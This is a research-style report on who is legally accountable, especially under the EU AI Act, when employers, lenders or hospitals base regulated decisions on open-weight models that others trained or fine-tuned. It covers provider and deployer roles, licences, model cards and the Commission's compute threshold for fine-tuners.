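# Who is accountable when a third party uses open-weight AI models for regulated decisions

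## What changes when a regulated decision rests on a model nobody sold?

Open-weight AI models are those whose weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, are available for anyone to download and run. An employer can use one to rank job applicants, a lender to score borrowers, or a hospital to sort patients by urgency. These are regulated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that carry special legal duties, such as giving reasons for a refusal, keeping records or checking for discrimination. Many of the rules assume a vendor who supplied the software, wrote its documentation, repairs its faults and can be served with legal papers. An open-weight model may have no such vendor, and the organisation making the decision may never have dealt with the people who trained the model or anyone who altered it.

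### From base model to download

The developer is whoever first trained a model, and the base model is the model as the developer releases it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because most public releases leave out the datasets and the training pipeline. A user can run, alter and test a model released this way, but cannot look up what data it was trained on.

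Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A firm that wants a recruitment tool might train a base model on several thousand CVs and the scores recruiters gave them. This produces a new set of weights, and the developer's test results may no longer hold for it. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Those experiments did not concern fairness between applicants, but the same problem applies there, so whoever changes the weights has to test again to find out what else changed.

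A licence sets the terms on which others may use the weights. The permissive licences borrowed from open-source software, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow almost any use, modification and redistribution, as long as copies include the licence text and copyright notices. They also disclaim warranties and liability. Other developers write their own terms. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), Meta's licence for its Llama models sets extra requirements for companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids using the model to improve competing ones.

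Some developers add an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, which could ban the use of their model in hiring or triage. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026 had a use policy, while 85% had an explicit licence. These policies may also be hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) says that it is unclear whether copyright covers weights, and that a developer may be unable to sue someone who received the model from an intermediate licensee. It adds that private companies will probably comply anyway, because a breach carries legal risk. Developers also usually cannot see what others do with their models (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

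Hugging Face is the leading model hub, a site where people upload, search for and download models. Each model normally has a model card, a page on which the uploader describes it. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 99.6% had a card, but only 183 had documentation that mentioned harmful bias or homogenisation, the subject an employer or lender would most need to read about. Even that count overstates how well the subject was documented, because the researchers searched for keywords and a one-line disclaimer was enough to be counted. Hubs do sometimes remove models, as Hugging Face did in 2022 and 2023 with models relating to Xi Jinping, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), but people who have already downloaded a model keep their copies.

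### What a vendor supplies and a download lacks

The usual alternative is to buy a service, where the weights stay on the vendor's servers and the customer sends text through an interface and gets an answer back. Under the standard arrangement, as the law firm Morgan Lewis describes it in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, the customer pays for access, the vendor maintains the model and caps its liability, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool.

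The table below compares one such bargain with weights from a hub under a permissive licence. The bargain consists of the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement and the data processing addendum that OpenAI (2025) put into effect in January 2026.

| What a vendor normally supplies | Hosted service on OpenAI's terms | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement with a named company | A licence that nobody signs |
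| Documentation | Documentation, and a warranty that the service conforms to it | A model card, as full or as thin as the uploader made it |
| Test results | Independent audits of security controls | Whatever the card reports |
| Audit rights | A copy of the audit report once a year; inspections of data handling where data protection law requires them | None, though the user can examine the weights directly |
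| Updates | The vendor updates the service and gives notice if it materially loses functions | The user has to find and install any new version |
| Incident notices | Notice of personal data breaches without undue delay | None |
| Indemnity | Cover for third-party intellectual property claims | None |
| Party to sue | OpenAI, in arbitration, in most cases for no more than twelve months' fees | No contractual claim; other law may supply one |

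A downloaded model comes with almost nothing on the list. But for a regulated decision, the vendor's promises cover less than they appear to. OpenAI's audits cover security, not whether the model ranks older applicants below younger ones. OpenAI promises to notify customers if personal data leaks, but not if it discovers that the model's answers are skewed. The customer is "solely responsible" for judging whether an output is accurate and suitable for its purpose.

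Other vendors often promise less. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack used a sample of contracts from the certification platform TermScout and found that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, 33% indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, and only 17% commit to complying with all applicable laws. Mack does not give the sample size, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that an organisation moving from a hosted service to a downloaded model gives up less financial protection than one might expect. It does lose a counterparty to negotiate with. Morgan Lewis reports that sophisticated buyers now press vendors for performance warranties and audit rights, and that vendors are slowly making concessions.

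An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can test the weights however it likes, keep its data on its own machines, and decide when the model changes. No outsider can switch the model off, either. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer could not do this to weights it had published. That protects a hospital from losing a model during a night shift, but it also means that a developer who finds a dangerous fault cannot recall the model. Tse and colleagues concede that fixes to open-weight models work only if the people who run them choose to install them. Z.AI publishes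 open weights itself, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating this problem.

### Companies A and B, and organisation C

In a simple example, company A trains a model and publishes the weights. B, a small firm, fine-tunes them and uploads the result to a public hub under its own name. Organisation C, which could be an employer, a lender or a hospital, downloads B's version and uses it to rank applicants, score borrowers or triage patients. No money passes between the three, and A has never heard of C.

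Each knows something the others do not. A knows what text went into the base model and how it performed in A's own tests. B knows which examples it used for fine-tuning. C knows who applied, what instructions it gave the model and who it rejected. Suppose C notices that applicants with career gaps keep appearing at the bottom of the list. The cause could be a pattern in A's training text, the scores in B's examples, or C's own instruction to favour "continuous experience". C can see the low rankings if it looks for them, but may have no way to tell which of these caused them.

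C may not even know that A exists. The permissive licences require users to keep the original notices, which name the rights-holder, but people mostly ignore the requirement. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. Among models whose uploaders had labelled them with a permissive licence, 95.8% lacked the licence text. Of the applications built on models with complete notices, only 5.75% kept them. The study concerned copyright compliance, and a missing notice does not make a model unsafe, but the notice is often the clearest way for C to trace a model back to A.

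Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has already done something close to what B does in the example. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere sells its product, so its customers at least have a company to complain to, while C has only a user name on a hub.

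### Three meanings of accountability

Being accountable for C's decision can mean owing a duty to a regulator. A financial supervisor may demand evidence that a scoring model works, or a medical authority may ask how a triage tool was tested, and either may be able to fine the organisation or order it to stop. Accountability can also mean answering to the person the decision affects, by telling a rejected applicant that software ranked her, giving her reasons, correcting an error in her file and letting a human look again. Or it can mean paying for harm the decision has done, whether through a court judgment, a settlement or an insurer.

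These can fall on different parties, and one can work while another fails. The lender in the example can tell a borrower that it refused him, and perhaps which facts counted against him, without any help from A. If the supervisor then asks what data the base model was trained on, the lender cannot say, because A never published it. B might legally owe compensation but have no assets to pay it. A vendor contract mainly affects who pays, since the parties can agree who covers a loss but cannot normally agree that a regulator will pursue only the vendor. The EU AI Act adds its own roles, provider and deployer, which depend on what a party does with a system and do not simply match A, B and C.

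### How far organisations already rely on open weights

The use of open-weight models is hard to measure because people can download them without a sale. The best recent evidence from inside companies is a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere over seven months. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb is therefore both fine-tuner and user, so B and C are in effect the same company. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model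 families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Both companies told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, though it could drop most of the others almost at once. A regulator that ordered C to stop using a model might face a similar delay.

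The chairmen wrote to warn against dependence on China and chose three companies as illustrations, so their findings do not show how common the practice is. The findings also do not show regulated decisions. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists the uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Hospitals and banks do have their own reason to download models, since running a model locally lets them keep patient files and loan applications on their premises.

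Download figures cover far more organisations, but in less detail. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American ones for 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In a separate study that counted only popular new models, the Chinese share was 44.2% and the American 27.9%. Individual users of the hub, the nearest match to firm B, accounted for another 13.9%, or about 851 million downloads, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. The House chairmen give 41% for Chinese models over the year before their report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). These figures don't measure use, because a company can download a model once and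 run it on millions of cases, or download it fifty times in testing and never deploy it. They do make it likely that company A is in another country, where C's regulator and courts may have little reach.

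## Who is the provider of a high-risk system built on downloaded weights?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, keeps its strictest rules for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and scoring people's creditworthiness. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The Act divides the duties for these systems between the provider, which must build the system properly and prove that it has done so, and the deployer, which uses the system at work and has fewer obligations. If C is an employer that ranks applicants with weights it downloaded from B, C is in most cases both the provider and the deployer.

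### A model is not yet a system

The high-risk rules apply to AI systems, and weights alone are only a model. Under recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions about the Act, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The base model that A publishes with a licence and a model card therefore cannot be high-risk in itself, though A may owe separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

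C turns the model into a system by writing an instruction that tells the model what to look for, adding code that feeds in the CVs, and showing recruiters the resulting list. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use". C can therefore be a provider without having any customers, even if a consultancy wrote the code for it.

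C probably can't avoid being the provider by arguing that its internal tool has no name and so was never put into service "under its own name or trademark". The phrase does fit poorly with software that no one sells. But companies rarely brand the tools they build for themselves, so if a missing name were enough to exempt them, the words "for own use" would cover almost nothing.

Article 25(1) deals with a different situation, in which another company has already released a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

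- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
- modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Lawyers tend to rely on the purpose trigger when a company uses a general AI tool for hiring. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose and so may take on provider obligations. That argument works for a licensed chat service but fits bare weights badly, because the trigger requires an "AI system, including a general-purpose AI system" that is already on the market. The wording looks deliberate, since paragraph 4 of the same article, on suppliers, lists "AI system" and "AI model" separately.

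C is still responsible despite the gap, because Article 3 already makes it a provider. But the gap affects whom C can turn to for help. When the purpose trigger applies, the system's earlier provider normally has to help the new one under Article 25(2), whereas if C assembles the first system itself, there is no earlier provider.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) could widen the difference. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The system is then high-risk from the start. An employer that ranked applicants with a hosted service presented this way would not be changing its intended purpose and, on a literal reading, would be only a deployer. This would not apply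 to A, however broadly it advertised its weights, because A has released no system. An employer using the same ranking prompt could therefore be a deployer on a hosted service and a provider on downloaded weights. However, DLA Piper reads the draft as leaving most of the burden with whoever directs the use, so the literal reading may not prevail.

### Is B's upload a model or a system?

B fine-tuned the model on CVs and recruiters' scores, and states in the model card that the result ranks applicants. That statement does not make the model a system. If B uploaded only weights, then under recital 97 it has released a model, as A did. B may have become the provider of a model by training it further, but it is not the provider of a high-risk system. If B also uploaded a program that takes a folder of CVs and returns a ranked list, it has probably released a system. The card would then help to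 show that the system is high-risk, because under the Act a system's intended purpose is the one the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation.

This distinction is slight. A model trained to give each CV a score needs only a few lines of standard code to run, and B's training examples affect the ranking far more than that code. A court might decide that such a model is already a system, since the definition in Article 3 depends on inferring outputs from inputs. But the recital supports the opposite reading, and C would be unwise to rely on B being the provider.

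Even if B releases a complete tool, B is a provider only if it supplies the tool in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. That probably includes a small firm that gives away a tool to advertise its skills, and probably excludes a student's hobby project. An open-source licence would not exempt B, because the exemption for openly licensed systems in Article 2(12) does not cover those released as high-risk systems.

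The table assumes that B acts commercially and that C uses the result to rank applicants.

| What B uploads | What C does | Provider of the high-risk system | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Writes the prompts and code around them | C | Article 3 |
| A complete ranking tool | Runs it unchanged | B, while C is the deployer | Article 3 |
| A complete ranking tool | Puts its own name on it | C, though a contract may allocate the duties differently | Article 25(1)(a) |
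| A complete ranking tool | Retrains it on C's past hires | C, if the change is a substantial modification | Article 25(1)(b) |
| A general chat application that clearly excludes high-risk uses | Ranks applicants with it anyway | C | Article 25(1)(c) |

### When HR borrows the staff assistant

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a June paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), applies the rules to recruiting. In its clearest case, a company licenses a chat system that the vendor has not released as high-risk and builds a tool on top. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs in a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider through the purpose trigger, although it has not altered the vendor's software. If the company used downloaded weights instead of the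 vendor's system, it would also be the provider, but through Article 3.

The case is harder when the company has no special hiring tool and licenses the chat system as an assistant for all its staff, including HR. Recruiters still screen and rank by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some have it compare candidates systematically by skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether this is close enough to a listed use to make the company a provider. He warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, against the Act's aim of matching the burden to the risk. CERRE's series had support or input from members including Microsoft, which sells this kind of assistant and has an interest in the answer. The worry is still reasonable, because under a low threshold a company could have to carry out a conformity assessment after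 one recruiter used the assistant to compare CVs for an afternoon.

The European Commission's draft guidelines partly clarify which tools fall under the recruitment heading. A tool is covered if it "appreciably influences" the hiring decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not make the decision. Software that displays an unaltered employment history may not be covered. A summary is somewhere in between, since it leaves things out. A comparison of candidates against the job requirements looks much more like evaluation.

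An employer that runs the assistant on downloaded weights is worse off than the company in Schnurr's example because it built the assistant and is therefore its provider. Paragraph 12 of the draft would then apply to what the employer tells its own staff. If the staff guidance presents the assistant as good for any task and does not rule out assessing candidates, the assistant could be high-risk from its first day, even if HR never uses it. Prohibiting this in the terms of use would not be enough if the training sessions showed recruiters how to compare CVs.

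Schnurr also considers an assistant that can plan and operate other software. It starts assessing candidates as part of a larger task, although nobody deployed it for that. He finds the purpose trigger poorly suited to this case because no one has decided to change the purpose. The Commission's draft addresses a related problem by judging linked agents together, based on their combined purpose.

### The exception for minor tasks

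Article 6(3) allows a provider to treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling, a term taken from the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as how well they will perform at work. C's tool profiles every applicant, so it does not qualify.

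Having a recruiter check the ranking does not change this. The Commission writes in the draft that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, although it can help to show that a task is only preparatory. C also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among one model that extracts facts, another that scores them and a script that sorts the scores, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system if it materially influences the decision.

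Some of the draft's recruiting examples qualify for the exception, including systems that organise CVs into a searchable database for recruiters, check a bar membership number against the official register, or schedule interviews. A system that writes a job description from skills the recruiter has listed is also exempt, but one that chooses the required qualifications itself is high-risk. So is a background-check tool that flags "unexplained employment gaps", which is close to the pattern C noticed in its own rankings. A provider that relies on the exception has to write down its reasons before first use and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can disagree, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

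### What C owes in each role

Article 16 lists the provider's duties and refers to the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Articles 26 and 27 set out the deployer's duties.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, assess conformity, sign an EU declaration, add the CE marking and register the system | Assess the effect on fundamental rights, if it is a public body, a private company providing public services, a lender, or a life or health insurer |
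| Data | Check that training, validation and test data are relevant and representative, and examine them for bias | Make sure that the input data is relevant and representative, where it controls that data |
| Documents | Write the technical documentation and instructions, and keep the documentation for ten years | Follow the instructions |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
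| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Faults | Correct or withdraw the system and inform the authorities | Suspend use if a risk appears, and tell the provider and the authorities |
| People affected | Put contact details on the system | Tell staff and their representatives before using it on them, and tell applicants that it plays a part in decisions about them |

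When C is both provider and deployer, it writes the instructions that it then has to follow and reports faults to itself. Article 43 lets providers of employment systems assess their own conformity, so no outside examiner checks C's work, and no one outside the company may read its documentation until an authority asks for it. C does have an advantage over an ordinary vendor because it knows the jobs and the applicants and can test the tool on exactly the decisions it will make.

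The data duty is the one C is least able to perform, because C often cannot see A's training text or B's examples. C could argue that it trained nothing, and that Article 10(6) limits the data rules to test data when a system's development involves no training of models. A regulator could answer that the tool depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. If the regulator is right, C must account for data it may never have seen.

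Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, extended several concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. These concessions include simpler documentation, lighter quality management and adjusted caps on fines, but they don't give C any information about the data.

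### Changing the system later

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release or first use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A provider that makes such a change to its own system has to assess conformity again, and a deployer that makes one to somebody else's system becomes that system's provider.

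Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. HR later feeds it performance reviews and attendance records so that it can judge existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that assesses candidates' videos. He considers this likely to be a substantial modification. He then removes parts of the story until the answer becomes doubtful:

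- HR uses the tool for every vacancy instead of only entry-level ones.
- HR retrains it regularly on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift its performance between demographic groups.
- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

Much depends on what the original assessment covered, so the provider has a reason to make it broad. An employer that is its own provider can plan yearly retraining in advance and limit how much the results may change. It also chooses when to replace the base model, so it can retest before switching.

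If an employer takes a complete tool from a hub, B may never have carried out a conformity assessment, which leaves no baseline for judging the employer's changes. Under a literal reading of the definition, every change then counts as unforeseen, and any change that affects compliance would make C the provider. It is also unclear how a change could affect compliance that B never established. Schnurr raises a similar difficulty about general-purpose systems, which usually have no assessed baseline either. He asks for guidance that lists which changes count as substantial and which do not, and suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one.

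### The new dates and the missing guidance

The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, according to a footnote in its May draft of the classification guidelines, and Schnurr reports that it is also working on guidelines about substantial modification. In late November 2026, the Commission's page for Article 25 linked to no guidelines, while its page for Article 3 linked to those on the definition of an AI system, so the Article 25 guidelines do not seem to be out yet. The classification guidelines do not appear to be final yet either. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

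The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was missing technical standards, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of those that providers need, on quality management. The postponement also covers Article 25, which is in section 3 of the Act's third chapter. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists sections 1 to 3 of that chapter as postponed. C can already tell that it will be a provider, but it does not yet have a provider's duties.

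Parts of the Act already bind C. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in the workplace among the practices prohibited since February 2025, so the retailer's video feature would probably be illegal if it inferred candidates' emotions from their faces or voices. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, and an employer whose chatbot interviews applicants must make sure the applicants know they are talking to a machine. Article 50 does not require C to tell applicants about a ranking they don't see. From February 2025 the Act also required companies to make sure their staff understood the AI they worked with, though the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have replaced this with a task for itself and the member states. Data protection and equality law apply regardless of the Act's timetable. The Omnibus also made it easier to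 test for discrimination. According to Orrick, it widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, provided this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

The Act makes an exception for systems already in use when the rules begin. Orrick reports that a system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The Commission's draft, which still gives the old cut-off of August 2026, extends the exception to systems already put into service. It also uses the phrase "significant changes in their designs", which may not be the same test. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could start using its ranking tool in November 2027, leave it unchanged, and possibly never have to meet the high-risk duties. This is easier with downloaded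 weights than with a hosted service, because no vendor can update them.

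## When does fine-tuning make someone the provider of a model?

B, the firm that fine-tuned the base model on CVs, is not the provider of a high-risk system if it uploaded only weights. But a separate chapter of the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many kinds of system. Most large open-weight language models fit that description. In principle, their providers must document the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If fine-tuning made B the provider of such a model, B could have a legal duty to record which examples it used to train the model to rank applicants, which is information C badly needs.

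The Act does not settle whether fine-tuning a model makes someone its provider. Article 25 covers systems, not models. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the case for treating fine-tuners as providers rests on two other provisions. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, and under Article 3(3), whoever develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market is its provider. Neither provision indicates how much fine-tuning is needed.

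### One third of the original compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as its indicator of a significant change. A company normally counts as a provider if its own training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

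The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data, which the copyright and summary duties cover. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because the same fine-tuning job takes more compute on a larger model.

Sometimes the developer has not published the original model's training compute and the fine-tuner cannot estimate it. The Commission then sets the threshold for fine-tuning compute at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and generally considers a model that produces language to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³.

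In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calls the one-third compute threshold an indicative criterion and insists on looking at each case. A common reading, found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), treats the threshold as a fixed line. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their official page listed no revised version on 1 May 2026.

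### How far below the line B is

For ordinary language models, the Commission suggests estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose B fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. That takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹, or about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If A used 10²⁴ operations to train the original, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²³, roughly 800 times higher. Even if B repeated the job every day for two years, the total would still be below it. The total matters because the Commission does not specify whether successive modifications add up, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

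A billion tokens is also a generous assumption. The number of parameters is the same for both companies, so the comparison depends on how much text each one used. To cross the threshold with this model, B would need about 800 billion tokens. At a thousand tokens per CV, that is 800 million CVs, more than one for every resident of the EU. A firm with five thousand CVs would have about 1/160,000 of the text needed.

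If A has not published its compute, B can count the parameters in the file it downloaded but may not be able to find out how many tokens A used. The substitute threshold for a model without systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²², and the billion-token job uses one-eightieth of that. For this model the substitute is a tenth of the real threshold, so a fine-tuner that used more compute than B could become a provider partly because A did not publish its own figure.

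B's fine-tuning therefore does not make it the provider of a general-purpose model under the Commission's test. The same is true of nearly any recruiter, lender or hospital that adapts a large model to its own records. For very small base models, fine-tuning can use a larger share of the original training compute, since their developers may have used far less.

Some companies do exceed the threshold. The clearest example is Anysphere, which built the Cursor models mentioned earlier on a base model from Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Anysphere's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the threshold. For the next version, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's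 own share at 85%, which would be about 17 times the threshold. Much of this compute went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

In July 2025 the European Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion and described it as mainly forward-looking. Less than a year later, a widely used product far exceeded it. A large bank with its own research team might also meet it one day, and keeping the model in-house would not prevent the bank from becoming the provider. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that affect the rights of people in the EU, which presumably include deciding who gets a loan.

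### What a new provider owes, and who documents the rest

Under Recital 109, a fine-tuner that becomes a provider is responsible only for its modification and does not take over the original developer's duties. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it used itself. If it is outside the EU, it may also need an authorised representative there. Its duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, so the fine-tuner has to notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks.

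A Commission spokesperson defended the high threshold by saying that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations, The Stack reported. Recital 109 weakens this argument because it already removes much of the burden. For an ordinary model, B would mostly have to describe its own CVs and scores. There is still a practical case for the threshold, since model hubs contain many small fine-tunes and the Commission could not supervise everyone who uploads them.

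Below the threshold, it is unclear who has to document the change. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for modifications it did not make. In the example, A would have to update its documents to cover CVs it has never seen, used by a firm it doesn't know. A could require its licensees to report changes, but Orrick warns that such terms may make a developer lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. Without those reports, a duty to describe B's examples would have no practical effect.

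B uploaded the model under its own name, which might change the answer. Orrick suggests that a licensee who markets a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, make a similar argument by analogy with the rule on putting a trademark on a high-risk system. In their example, a "Prompt Company" that offers its staff a "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the model's provider, but could avoid this by calling it "UnicornGPT". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's text, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. Uploads to a hub also normally appear under the uploader's account name, so a strict rule about names would turn many commercial fine-tuners into providers, although the one-third criterion was meant to spare them.

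### When the developer has excluded the EU

Under the guidelines, a company can also become a model's provider without doing any training. Suppose A releases its weights only outside the EU and C, an employer in Lyon, builds its ranking tool on them. A is normally still the provider, because the European Commission considers a model to be on the EU market once someone there puts a system containing it into service. But if A has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the provider is whoever integrates the model into a system for the EU, in this case C.

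C would be in a worse position than a fine-tuner who crosses the compute threshold. Recital 109 limits the duties of someone who modifies a model, but C has modified nothing, so there is no obvious reason why its duties wouldn't cover the whole model. It might have to publish a summary of training data that only A has seen. It would probably also be breaching A's licence.

The rule is less clear for a public hub. The Commission counts a first upload to a hub for download in the EU as placing the model on the market, which would make A the provider. A sentence in the licence excluding the EU might override this, or it might not be unequivocal if people in the EU can still download the model. Jewitt and colleagues found that uploaders rarely pass on even short permissive licences, so B's version could easily reach C without A's exclusion, and C may not know the exclusion exists.

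### Scanning for consequences

Hacker and Holweg wrote in response to the Commission's consultation draft of April 2025, which already contained the one-third criterion. They object mainly that a little training can greatly change a model's behaviour, so compute alone is a poor guide to risk. They would keep the threshold but also require whoever modifies a model to carry out a "consequence scan", a structured check of how the change might harm the people it affects. If the scan found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used.

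The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product can fail and rank them by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. The table compares the results with those of the one-third criterion.

| Change to the model | Provider under the one-third criterion? | Provider under Hacker and Holweg's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, where the model looks up documents before answering | No, since nobody trains anything | No, unless the documents could contribute to a catastrophe, such as nuclear safety files |
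| Light fine-tuning on well-chosen company data | No | No, if the scan finds no major risk |
| Light fine-tuning on biased data | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from human ratings | Only above a third | Yes, unless tests show that the risks have not changed |
| Retraining that removes safeguards | No, as it usually takes little compute | Yes |
| Distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one | Depends on the smaller model's own training | Yes, as the provider of an entirely new model |

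Hacker and Holweg do not treat everyone who builds on a model as its provider. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves outdated manuals and gives workers dangerous instructions. Hacker and Holweg would not treat the company that built the assistant as a model provider, even though people could die. The fault is in the choice of documents, and the safety tests the Act requires for models would probably miss it because the tests would compare the answers with the same outdated manuals. Hacker and Holweg would leave this case to ordinary liability law and the rules for high-risk systems.

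Fine-tuning on skewed data is different because the bias ends up in the weights. Their examples are models for housing and car insurance, neither of which is a high-risk use under the Act. They treat reinforcement learning from human ratings more strictly because it changes how a model weighs competing aims. They describe a chatbot whose trainers left out psychological warning signs, so it sometimes gives suicidal users harmful advice. Reinforcement learning can also take a lot of compute. They cite an estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model.

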